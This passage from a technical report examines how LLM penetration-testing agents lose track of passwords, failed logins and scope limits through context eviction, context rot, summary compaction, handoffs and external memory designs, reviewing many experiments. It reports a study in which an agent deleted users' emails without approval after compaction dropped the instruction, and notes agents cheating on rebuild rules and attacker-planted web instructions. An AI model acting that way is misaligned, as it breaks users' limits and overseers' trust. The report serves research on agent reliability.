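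| Phase sizes | First phase no longer whole | Fidelity after ten phases |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | At phase 7 | 60% |
| Crawl is phase 2 | At phase 4 | 80% |
| Crawl is phase 9 | At phase 9 | 30% |

Every row has the same average phase size, so dividing the window by that average gives a poor forecast for any one run. Noumi and colleagues prove that this shortcut works when the window is much larger than a phase, but this window holds only six or seven phases. A late crawl is especially destructive because it pushes six earlier phases out of the window at once.

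The 80% in the middle row is also worse than it looks, because the formula weights all phases equally and the two missing ones are the initial reconnaissance and the crawl, which everything afterwards depends on.

A phase larger than the window breaks the model, since even its own record won't fit. Noumi and colleagues propose splitting the input of such a phase into batches of about half the window. They have written the batching code for Inspectra but not connected it, because every repository they have tested so far has fitted into one batch.

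Short tests rarely get near these limits. By Peng and colleagues' totals, an agent called XBow-Comp, running Claude Opus 4.6, used about 42,000 tokens per call on the medium XBOW challenges it solved. On the hard ones it solved, it made four times as many calls, at about 44,000 tokens each. The average probably rose so little because the coding tool XBow-Comp runs on compacts long transcripts, which Peng and colleagues saw mostly on hard challenges. CTFSOLVER, using the same model, averaged about 16,000 tokens per call on hard challenges by giving each of several agents one line of attack and at most 30 rounds. These averages cover only solved challenges, so they leave out the long unsuccessful runs in which eviction is most likely.

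## Records still in the window that the model overlooks

An agent can also fail to use a password that the harness has kept in the context window. Instead, it starts searching for credentials or logs in with the wrong ones. Context rot is the decline in a model's ability to use information still in the window as the window fills.

If a search of a call's exact input doesn't find the password, the harness evicted it. If the password is there, context rot is one possible explanation, but the model may also have noticed the password and chosen another approach, or it may make the same mistake with a short input. To show context rot, a test must find that the model does better on the same task with less surrounding text.

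A larger window prevents eviction, but it lets the harness send more text, and the model can overlook a fact in it. Cutting text can sometimes help with context rot. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations about building web pages, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did better on a sample of 12 dialogues when the testers shortened its context, even to 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped relatively well with long conversations, so the problem depends on the model.

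### Where the idea comes from

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested whether the position of a fact affects a model's ability to find it. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy across six model families was highest when the relevant item was at the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle. In an agent's transcript, every finding starts at the end and moves further from it as output accumulates. In the invented engagement, the password from turn 6 is the newest item at turn 7, but by turn 40 another 33 turns of output follow it.

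The term "context rot" comes from *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that makes a search database for AI applications. Chroma hid a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked 18 models a question that the sentence answered, changing only the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the question resembled the sentence less closely. But Chroma tried 11 positions for the sentence and found no notable difference between them, so the U shape doesn't appear on every task.

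### A test with real penetration-testing output

Deng and colleagues ran a controlled test of context rot on penetration-testing material. They wrote 50 tasks based on a GOAD network, each with a description of the situation, some accumulated output and one instruction, such as taking a service account's password from earlier tool output and trying to log in with it. Every task had one clearly correct response. They padded each task with real scan results and session histories to fill from 10% to 90% of the model's window, in steps of 10 percentage points. Three models did every version three times, for a total of 4,050 responses.

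Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full and then fell in a roughly straight line. The token counts below follow from the sizes of the three windows:

| Window filled | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Accuracy, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,800 tokens | 20,000 | 100,000 | Above 90% |
| 40% | 51,200 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 94% |
| 60% | 76,800 | 120,000 | 600,000 | 78% |
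| 80% | 102,400 | 160,000 | 800,000 | 61% |

In 42% of the failures above 40% load, the models ignored relevant information from earlier in the input. In 31% they invented tool output, and in 27% they ran a plausible but wrong command. Only the first group clearly meets this report's test for state loss. If that group's share was the same at 80% load, the models overlooked something they needed in about one response in six.

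The tasks are easier than a real engagement in that each instruction names the fact the model needs. At turn 40 of the invented engagement, nothing tells the agent that the password from turn 6 has become relevant again. But an agent in a real engagement often repeats an important finding in its own messages, which gives the model several chances to notice it, so in that respect the tasks are harder.

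The padding came from other runs on GOAD, so it probably contained other accounts' passwords and hashes, and a fuller window would have held more of them. The results therefore don't show whether the models failed because the input was long or because it contained more credentials that looked like the right answer.

### A share of the window or a number of tokens

The 40% mark is a share, and PentestGPT v2 uses it as one, compressing less relevant text as the window approaches 40% full. Other researchers put the start of the decline at a fixed amount of text. Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues (2026), in *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, cite four studies from 2023 to 2025 for a decline that begins at roughly 10,000 tokens, or between 10,000 and 32,000 depending on the model. Their own agent has a 400,000-token window and hands over to a fresh session at 30,000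 tokens, or 7.5% of it. The 40% rule would let the same window fill to 160,000 tokens. (They chose 30,000 so that a handover would occur in every challenge, and didn't measure a decline at that point.)

Deng and colleagues give no separate results for each model. If their 94% at 40% load is a plain average of the three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro must have scored at least 82%, because the other two could not have scored above 100%. Its input at that load was 400,000 tokens, so a collapse at 32,000 tokens can't be a general rule for tasks like these.

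The average fell by 16 points between 40% and 60% load, which could mean that all three models declined together, or that GPT-4o alone fell by 48 points while the other two held steady. Only the first pattern would support one percentage for every model, so the average doesn't establish the share as the right measure either.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also describes the threshold as a share of the maximum context length. It reports that F1 score (a measure that combines finding the right items with avoiding wrong ones) drops suddenly from about 0.55 to 0.3 once the input passes a certain fraction of a 128,000-token maximum. Because there is only one maximum length, any share of it is also a fixed number of tokens, so the result can't show whether the threshold depends on the share or the token count. The paper attributes the drop to training that adapts models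 mainly to short and medium inputs. If that is right, the threshold depends on the input lengths each model was trained on, and the advertised window is only a rough guide to those.

The decline also depends on the task, and it will appear sooner when the model has to connect differently worded statements than when it has to copy out a password. I therefore expect any fixed threshold, whether 40% or 30,000 tokens, to be wrong for many combinations of model and task, so a team building a harness would do better to measure its own.

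### Long inputs or similar-looking records

Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, suggests why the kind of text might matter more than the amount. The model gives each earlier token a raw score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the needed fact is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the fact's score and the $s_j$ are the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose that 32,000 unrelated tokens each score 15 below the fact. Together they take about 1% of the attention, while a single rival with the same score as the fact would take half. If the unrelated tokens score only 10 below the fact, they take 59%, so length alone can hurt when the fact doesn't stand out. (Real models do this many times in parallel, so this is a simplification.)

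Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five small open models recall a statement that is still in the context window. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the river. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when no statement gave a different code and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did.

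The size of that drop is misleading, because the input contains two codes for the river and nothing marks 4821 as the correct one, so even a perfect model would have to guess. The more useful results are that neutral text barely lowered this model's accuracy, and that statements about other words lowered it only a little in short inputs. Liu also cites earlier work on a task with a well-defined answer. Models had to report the latest of several values, and their accuracy fell towards zero as the updates accumulated.

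That earlier task resembles a penetration test, where a transcript may hold scans of the same server from before and after a restart, or an old and a new password for the same account. The later entry is normally correct, but the model has to notice which one came later.

Chroma's tests included passages that resembled the answer but that a careful reader could rule out, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about a classmate. One such passage lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to state that they could find no answer, while the GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. In a penetration test, the first kind of failure would lead the agent to repeat discovery, and the second would lead it to try wrong passwords and use up the guesses that a lockout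 policy allows.

### Current models: one fact or several

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. In its retrieval test, the model must find the right item among eight similar ones in a long conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 out of 100 on inputs up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 over the full range. Those averages imply a score of about 45 between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3.

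Both models still averaged about 98 over the full range on a different test, in which they learned to classify items from a long list of labelled examples. Their scores probably stayed high because many of the examples are useful, so missing some does little harm, whereas a password may appear only once.

Some models also decline much more than others over the same lengths. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 8.5% and that of GLM-4.7, in its non-reasoning mode, fell by 60.5%. Some of these declines are partly due to eviction, because the test harness removes the middle of any input that exceeds a model's window.

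Losses also show up well below 128,000 tokens on ordinary documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, although one model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from invented answers. When asked about things that the documents never mentioned, Llama 3.3 70B made up answers 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

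An agent usually has to combine several facts, which is harder than finding one. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured how widely the evidence for each answer was spread, as the fraction of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. For all four models, scores fell sharply as the texts got longer when the evidence was widely spread, but stayed fairly stable when it was in one place. These are correlations across existing questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern.

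By that measure, the decision at turn 40 of the invented engagement is close to the worst case. The facts it needs range from the customer's limit at the start of the input to the name from turn 39, so nearly all the irrelevant text lies between them.

Qin and colleagues also measured the longest chain of dependent steps in each answer. Doubling the length of that chain was associated with about the same drop in score as doubling the length of the text.

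Anthropic's results for its own models show a similar gap between looking up facts and chaining them. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, gives the model a long list of links between nodes. One version asks for every node that links directly to a given node, and the other asks the model to follow links outward over several steps. Agentpedia, a site for developers, quotes these F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

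| Task and input length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow links over several steps, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Follow links over several steps, 1 million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Find direct links, 1 million tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |

Mythos 5 makes few mistakes in finding direct links even at 1 million tokens, but its score on longer chains falls by almost 12 points as the input grows from 256,000 to 1 million tokens. Some of that loss may come from the task itself because, as Chroma points out, a longer input means a bigger graph to search.

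A score of 91 on chained links at 256,000 tokens suggests that serious decline now starts much later for the best models than it did for the 2024 models that Deng and colleagues tested, although the tasks differ and the results can't be compared directly. Long engagements can reach that length. A typical PentestGPT v2 run on GOAD makes 234 calls, which would produce about 351,000 tokens at the invented engagement's 1,500 tokens per turn if the harness cut nothing.

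Anthropic also states that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". Its window holds 1 million tokens, so a run of that length must rely on notes or summaries as well as recall within the window. The statement doesn't show how much each contributes.

Context rot can also end a run even if the agent never repeats a scan or uses a wrong password. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four flagship models on long research tasks and found that they gave up, or offered uncertain wrong answers, long before the context window was full. A penetration-testing agent that did the same would stall or write its report early, and counting repeated commands would not detect the failure.

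## Records damaged by summaries and handoffs

The usual remedy for a full context window or context rot is to shorten the transcript, which most agents do by having a model summarize it. In compaction, the harness replaces older transcript text with the summary and continues the run. In a handoff, the harness starts a new model session whose only information about the earlier work is the summary. Both free a lot of space in the window, but the rest of the engagement then depends on what a model included in a single summary.

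OpenAI's coding agent Codex compacts its history in the usual way. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex has a token threshold for each model, set below the size of the context window. When the transcript crosses it, the harness sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise, and the summary replaces the history. Google's Gemini CLI works similarly, while Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs. *Slipstream* reports that agent systems now compact well before the window is full, to avoid context rot.

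Each compaction after the first summarizes a history that already contains the previous summary. Summarizing the full record again would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session costs $13 with Claude Fable 5 and takes about 26 minutes to generate. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

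### What a summary leaves out

A model that summarizes text and a harness that deletes it both discard details before anyone knows which ones later steps will need. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) observes that specific values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules disappear first, while the broad pattern survives. A penetration test depends heavily on such details, including the exact characters of a password and the conditions under which an attempt failed.

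A bad summary can do more harm than a missing record. In the invented engagement, a summary might reduce the two failed logins to "the password from the settings file does not work on the other servers", which would discourage the agent from trying the login that succeeds at turn 40. If the harness had deleted the failed logins and kept the password, the agent would have had no such reason to skip that login.

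Long lists of failed attempts are hard to shorten for a more basic reason. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a compacted version of a list needs about as much room as the list itself if a reader must be able to tell correctly whether any possible item is on it. An agent has this problem when it needs to check whether it has already tried a particular password on a particular account. A note such as "tried common passwords, none worked" is short because it omits which passwords the agent tried on which accounts.

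They also gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would ask whether an item was in the set. The answers afterwards were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing sets compactly, made far fewer errors at the same size. An engagement with 40 failed logins is a much easier case, since a summary can list all 40 if the model identifies them as worth keeping.

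Summaries can also lose prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction. Users had given 269 instructions before the compactions, and the summaries that followed kept 81% of them. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, the group that includes a customer's scope limits.

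An agent can break a prohibition after a summary drops it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

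In a larger test, Wang and colleagues found that compaction methods kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Most of the methods were small open models or simple trimming, so this average is a poor guide to the best current models. Even GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest they tested, kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98% of constraints depending on the setting.

The customer's rules are fairly easy to protect because the harness has them from the start. In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, the standing instructions return after every compaction, but rules in the user's first message survive only if the summary repeats them. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each constraint into a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary, and the list kept more than 90% of the constraints. Happe and Cito's agent also avoids the problem, by putting its scenario text in every prompt. A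 record of a failed login is harder to protect because nobody knows about the failure in advance, so the record has to pass through the summary unless the harness also writes it to a database or graph.

### Summaries of summaries

When each summary draws on the last one, a fact has to survive every pass. If each pass keeps a share $\lambda$ of the facts, the share left after $k$ passes is

$$\lambda^k$$

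Five passes leave 59% of the facts at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 17% at $\lambda = 0.7$. If a step needs three old facts, and each independently has a 59% chance of surviving, all three survive about 21% of the time. Noumi and colleagues use the same formula with an assumed $\lambda = 0.85$, which they call generous.

Salle and colleagues report data that can be used to check the formula. They had three models rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the fifteenth 2.41. The last row of the table shows the corresponding share of rules kept.

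| Share of facts kept | After 1 pass | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ = 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| $\lambda$ = 0.85 | 85% | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| $\lambda$ = 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Rules in Salle and colleagues' runs | 69% | Not reported | 36% | 20% |

The measured losses start out like the $\lambda = 0.7$ row and end up close to the 0.9 row, so no single value of $\lambda$ fits. A large part of the loss happens at the first summary, and rules that survive it are more likely to survive later ones. Applying the formula to a measurement of one compaction predicts that 3% of the rules remain after ten, but 36% did.

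Differences between models probably explain much of this. Per compaction, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51. When some models lose nearly everything at once and others lose little, the average across them will level off. Some agents in these runs also began cheating before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it.

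*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a long document containing twelve facts. When each summary overwrote the last, the model recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and did worst when compaction was most frequent. When the harness kept the original text and fetched the relevant part for each question, recall stayed near 95%.

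An agent may recover a lost fact and then lose it again. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and went through 108 compactions with ten planted facts to retain. Only two summaries contained all ten. Both came just after the agent had found the facts again in a file search, and the facts were gone by the next summary. When the harness reinserted the facts after every compaction, 53 of 138 summaries contained all ten.

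Losses compound more when an agent compacts more often. In the GOAD run estimated earlier at 351,000 tokens, a harness that compacts at 95% of a 200,000-token window would compact once, while one that compacts at 30,000 tokens would compact at least eleven times. Repeated loss is therefore mostly a risk for agents that compact early and for engagements that last days or weeks.

### An early test of injected summaries

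The original PentestGPT had a much harsher limit than any of these, because its modules took in only the last five exchanges, whatever the size of the model's window. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) ran it with GPT-4o on a practice machine called Symfonos 2. By the time the agent had credentials for SSH, a remote login service, it had forgotten that the machine offered SSH, and it failed the task.

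They then added a running "summary of summaries" meant to preserve everything important from the whole test. They compared the two versions on two practice machines, using Llama 3.1 405B with an 8,000-token window. The original completed 9 of 21 tasks and the new version completed 11. Both extra tasks were in exploitation, one on each machine.

Two extra tasks in a single trial are weak evidence, especially since human testers carried out many of the steps. After a failed task, the testers also gave the model the correct command and its outcome, so an early mistake did not end the test as it might in a real engagement. An improvement is still plausible, because the previous design lost everything older than five exchanges. However, the new design has the compounding problem described above, and its summaries can still lose facts that an engagement needs.

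### The CHAP experiment

Vangeli and colleagues, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, presented a fuller test in February 2026. Their system, Context Handoff for Autonomous Penetration testing (CHAP), has agents work in shifts. An agent can hand over at a natural break, such as after gaining access to a machine, and the harness forces a handoff when the context passes 30,000 tokens. A separate agent writes a note for the successor covering the current position, the network, open sessions, what has worked and what has failed. It is instructed to save space by cutting explanation, never facts, and to mark anything unexplored as untried.

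Vangeli and colleagues reproduce one of these notes, from a challenge that the first agent handed over at step 61 and its successor solved at step 98. The note records that a default login failed and that the site requires a token tied to the session, so the successor knows the conditions of the attempt. It also lists an open port that nobody had examined beyond the first scan.

The test used 11 challenges based on real vulnerabilities, each with a single target machine. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 Codex mini, which has a 400,000-token window. They received the target's address and no hints, and had up to 220 steps. Vangeli and colleagues ran the whole set twice with CHAP and twice without it, in one continuous session per challenge.

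| | Without handoffs | With CHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved in each run | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Challenges solved at least once in two runs | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Average cost per challenge | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average cost when solved | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average cost when not solved | $1.31 | $0.86 |
| Average steps per challenge | 175.9 | 177.0 |
| Average steps when solved | 82.2 | 101.6 |

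One extra solved challenge per run is weak evidence that handoffs help. The two runs without handoffs had identical set-ups and solved three challenges each, but had only one in common. That variation is larger than the gap between the two methods. Across all attempts, CHAP succeeded in 8 of 22 and the baseline in 6 of 22. If handoffs made no difference and the attempts were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about three times in four.

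The results may be weak evidence that CHAP improves consistency, since it solved three challenges in both runs. But the challenge that only the baseline solved required the agent to discover credentials and then use them, and carrying facts forward should matter most in that sort of task. One challenge is too few to show whether CHAP helps or hurts on such tasks.

The 32.4% saving is better supported, because a handoff directly shortens the input to every later call. It came entirely from unsuccessful attempts, which often ran towards the step limit. Solved challenges cost slightly more with CHAP and took about 20 more steps. Vangeli and colleagues attribute the extra steps to information lost at handoff, which forces the next agent to reorient itself.

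That may be right, but the two averages cover different sets of attempts. If CHAP's two additional successes took 160 steps each, which is possible given that its longest success took 182, the other six would average about 82 steps, the same as the baseline. Comparing only the challenges that both methods solved, or counting repeated scans in the command logs that Vangeli and colleagues released, would show whether successors redid work.

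The experiment also provides little evidence about repeated handoffs. Solved challenges averaged one handoff, and all challenges together averaged 2.41. The targets were single machines, and the model's large context window may have left little context rot for CHAP to fix. Vangeli and colleagues acknowledge that the 30,000-token trigger may have been too early. They did not compare CHAP with ordinary compaction, so it is unknown whether notes written for penetration testers work better than a general summary.

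### Notes that accumulate

CHAP avoids summarising summaries by giving each new agent every earlier note unchanged. The next note adds only what the earlier ones lack, so a fact in the first note is rewritten only once, however many handoffs follow. If each rewriting keeps 90% of the facts, CHAP's fifth successor would have 90% of what the first agent knew, whereas repeated summarising would leave 59%.

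The notes take up space in the next agent's context. Twenty notes of 1,500 tokens each, the size Noumi and colleagues assume for a phase summary, would total 30,000 tokens, so the next agent would reach CHAP's threshold before doing any work. Old notes can also go out of date, so the agent may receive conflicting records, as it does in a long transcript.

Noumi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the harness keeps facts that must survive to the end in a separate store and inserts them word for word each time, while summaries cover the rest. This works for passwords and scope limits, which are obviously important, but helps less with a detail such as an odd hostname, whose importance nobody recognises until later.

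### How far coding results apply

Current coding agents handle compaction better than these losses might suggest. Salle and colleagues varied the harness's compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed on long programming and research tasks. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction when reproducing research papers, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

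They attribute much of this resilience to the agent's ability, in these benchmarks, to reread its saved work after a compaction. A penetration-testing agent can also reread saved scan results, but it has no file recording a failed login unless it writes one. Compaction therefore probably does more damage in a penetration test than in coding benchmarks.

None of the alternatives that Salle and colleagues tried beat the default summary. Giving the agent a complete copy of the old transcript on disk did not help, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. When a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before.

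*The Complexity Trap* reports that agents solved as many software tasks when old tool output was hidden as when it was summarised, and at a lower cost. Hiding the output keeps the agent's commands, so the command from a failed login would still be on record.

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov, 2026) also removes the summarising model. The agent labels its work as linked episodes, and a fixed rule determines which to drop, starting with actions whose results already exist in the environment. One session completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a separate session for each task. Since separate sessions did equally well, the tasks evidently did not require facts from one another, whereas the tasks in a long engagement do.

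Improving summaries may be easier than replacing them. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model on its summaries and actions together, rewarding both based on whether the task succeeds. The trained model wrote more detailed summaries and did better on two benchmarks of software and command-line work. Nobody has yet published the same test on penetration-testing tasks, where the reward would have to depend on facts from early in a run.

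An agent can repeat work even when its summary is accurate. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied data-analysis agents that rewrote their working memory at every step. After each rewrite, most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. Among the agents that tended to answer too early, 81% of repeated steps checked a value that was still in memory. With this memory, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 calls or more, at eight times the cost, and none did without it.

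## Records kept outside the conversation

A record of a failed login is safest outside the transcript, where eviction and compaction can't remove it. Many agents therefore keep their findings in an external store, which can be a file, database or graph. The model still works only from the text of each call, so the agent or its harness has to save the right facts and put them back into the model's context when a decision depends on them.

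### What the designs record and return

The task tree of the original PentestGPT, from 2023, is the oldest of the four designs below. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TermiAgent, which stores its history as a tree of decisions. PentestGPT v2 adds a database to a tree. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang and colleagues) describes Intentest, an agent that links facts and planned actions in a graph.

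| Design | What the record contains | Who writes it | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT's task tree | An outline of tasks, with the status and findings of each | The model, as text | The whole outline |
| TermiAgent's memory tree | What the agent did and learned at each decision | The harness, which also compresses it | The records between the current decision and the start |
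| PentestGPT v2's database | Hosts, services, credentials, sessions, vulnerabilities | Mostly code that parses tool output | Entries on the current target, the path so far, summaries of other branches |
| Intentest's graph | Verified facts and intended actions | The agents, after each task | The nearby part of the graph |

The task tree survives when old messages drop out of the conversation, but the model still receives all of it each time, so it takes up more of the window as findings accumulate. Wang and colleagues argue that the tree's text easily outgrows the window when a network yields many findings. The model also updates the tree by rewriting text, and it can drop or change an entry, as it can when writing a summary. PentestGPT v2 avoids this risk by updating its tree with ordinary code.

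In TermiAgent's tree, each branch is a choice, such as which service to attack or which exploit to try. Before a decision, the harness traces the path from the current node back to the start and gives the model only the records on that path. For example, an agent attacking a mail server doesn't have to read about failed attacks on a web server. The planner gets a short account of progress, while the component that writes commands gets a more detailed overview of earlier commands and their results.

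The more common way to look up notes is a similarity search, which compares the meaning of texts. Mai and colleagues rejected it because addresses, port numbers and commands have little meaning to compare. Following the path works only if the branches are independent, but shared passwords connect them. In the invented engagement, the agent finds a password on the web server's branch and needs it on the database server's branch, but the path from the database server back to the start doesn't pass through the web server. TermiAgent also lists every path through the tree, marked as tried or untried, but that helps only if the list includes the password.

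PentestGPT v2 handles this case better because it looks up facts by host and service as well as by position in the tree. When the agent obtains a new credential, the harness also passes it to untested ideas elsewhere in the tree that might need it. The password would reach the database server's branch if the tree already contained the idea of logging in there. When the agent leaves a branch, the harness keeps a summary of what it found, whether the branch is still open, and what to try next.

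Deng and colleagues wrote interfaces for 38 security tools that turn each tool's output into fixed fields, which makes the entries consistent. But a parser catches an open port in a scan more easily than a fact in ordinary prose. It could miss a finding like the name "mkeller", which the agent reads in a document at turn 39.

Intentest's graph has two kinds of node. Facts are things that an agent has verified about the target, and intents are things to try next. In symbols, the graph is

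$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{I}, E_{f \to i}, E_{i \to f})$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of facts and $\mathcal{I}$ the set of intents. The edges in $E_{f \to i}$ lead from facts to the intents that they support, and those in $E_{i \to f}$ lead from intents to the facts that they produced. Edges never form a loop. Because an intent can have several incoming edges, the graph can record a decision that depends on facts from different places. The login at turn 40 would have edges from the password, the username and the database server, and its success would add a new fact, the session.

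Several agents share the graph and communicate only through it. An agent claims an intent, carries it out and writes the results as new facts. If it hasn't finished after 180 seconds, the harness tells it to stop probing and gives it another 90 seconds to report any partial facts from the logs. A planning task runs when new facts have arrived and no unclaimed intents remain.

The harness rejects any intent that doesn't start from a verified fact, which blocks some of the model's inventions and some instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. It doesn't block bad intents that start from verified facts. The customer's limits on the test need separate protection. Intentest's database has a "scope" table, but it keeps the identifiers of different projects apart and doesn't hold the rules of an engagement.

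This graph also has no state for an intent that was tried and failed. An intent can only be created, claimed, concluded or completed. Unless an agent records the failure as a fact, with the account and password it used, another agent may plan the same attempt. An intent whose agent stops responding goes back to "created", so another agent can claim it and repeat the work.

### Testing whether the records help

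Mai and colleagues tested TermiAgent on 230 hosts. Each host had one service with a real, published vulnerability and up to seven harmless services as distractions. The agent had five attempts per host to obtain a shell, meaning command-line access to the machine, and one success was enough.

With Qwen3-30B, an open model, TermiAgent succeeded on 118 hosts when the harness gave the model only the current path of the tree, and on 39 when it gave the entire tree. Removing TermiAgent's library of ready-made exploits caused a smaller drop, from 118 to 83. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, succeeded on 67 hosts with only the current path, more than the much larger Qwen3-30B did with the entire tree.

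Both versions stored the same information, so this experiment shows the benefit of leaving some of it out of the model's context, not the benefit of storing it. The whole tree may have outgrown the context window, or the model may have overlooked facts in it. The test also couldn't expose the weakness of following the path, because each host was a separate target, no host required a password from another, and the attempt ended at the first shell.

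An automated version of the original PentestGPT obtained no shells on these hosts with any of four models. In more than half of its attempts, it issued scan commands with a placeholder instead of the target's address. In the original design, the person running the commands could fill in the address, so automating the system removed part of its memory.

Deng and colleagues come closer to testing a store. They built up PentestGPT v2 in steps, using GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode:

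| Version | Web challenges solved | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with a shell and a sliding window | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The memory part improved all three results, but the size of its contribution is hard to interpret because Deng and colleagues added it only to a system that already had the tools and the planner. The table covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three parts. It does not show how much the memory would help the basic agent, or how much the planner would help if the memory had been added first.

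Even without the memory part, the planner keeps a tree outside the transcript, with a snapshot of the state at each node. The last row therefore shows the gain from adding a database and a more selective input to that tree. Part of that gain may come from the shorter input alone, because the memory part replaces the sliding window and applies the 40% compression rule. Running the same system with the compression but without the database would separate the two effects.

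Deng and colleagues report the best of three runs, although the caption of one table calls the same figures averages. On the web challenges, the full system's best run solved 85%, and its three runs averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The eight-point gain over the version without memory is probably real because it is large compared with that variation, but the paper gives no average for that version.

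On GOAD, the full system compromised the same four hosts in all three runs. If the three hosts reported for the version without memory are also a best result, none of its runs reached four. If the memory made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance about one time in 20. The extra host is therefore stronger evidence than a one-host difference usually is, though it comes from a single network.

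Best-of-three scoring also hides how reliable a single run is. This matters especially for memory, because an agent that loses a password in two of three runs gets the same score as one that never loses it.

These results don't show that the memory worked by preventing state loss. The median web challenge took only 12 model calls, or about 18,000 tokens at the invented engagement's rate, which leaves little time for anything to be lost. The eight or so extra challenges the full system solved were probably longer than the median, but a tidier input could explain them equally well. The case for preventing state loss is stronger on GOAD, where the median run had 234 calls. Deng and colleagues attribute the fourth host to credentials the agent kept long enough to use. They don't report how often each version lost a credential or repeated a scan, which would test this explanation directly.

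The memory didn't remove the limits completely. PentestGPT v2 worked out how to attack the fifth GOAD host but failed because of token constraints. In the failed runs that Li and colleagues labelled, it also forgot clues almost as often as Claude Code did.

### Intentest and the 40-round limit

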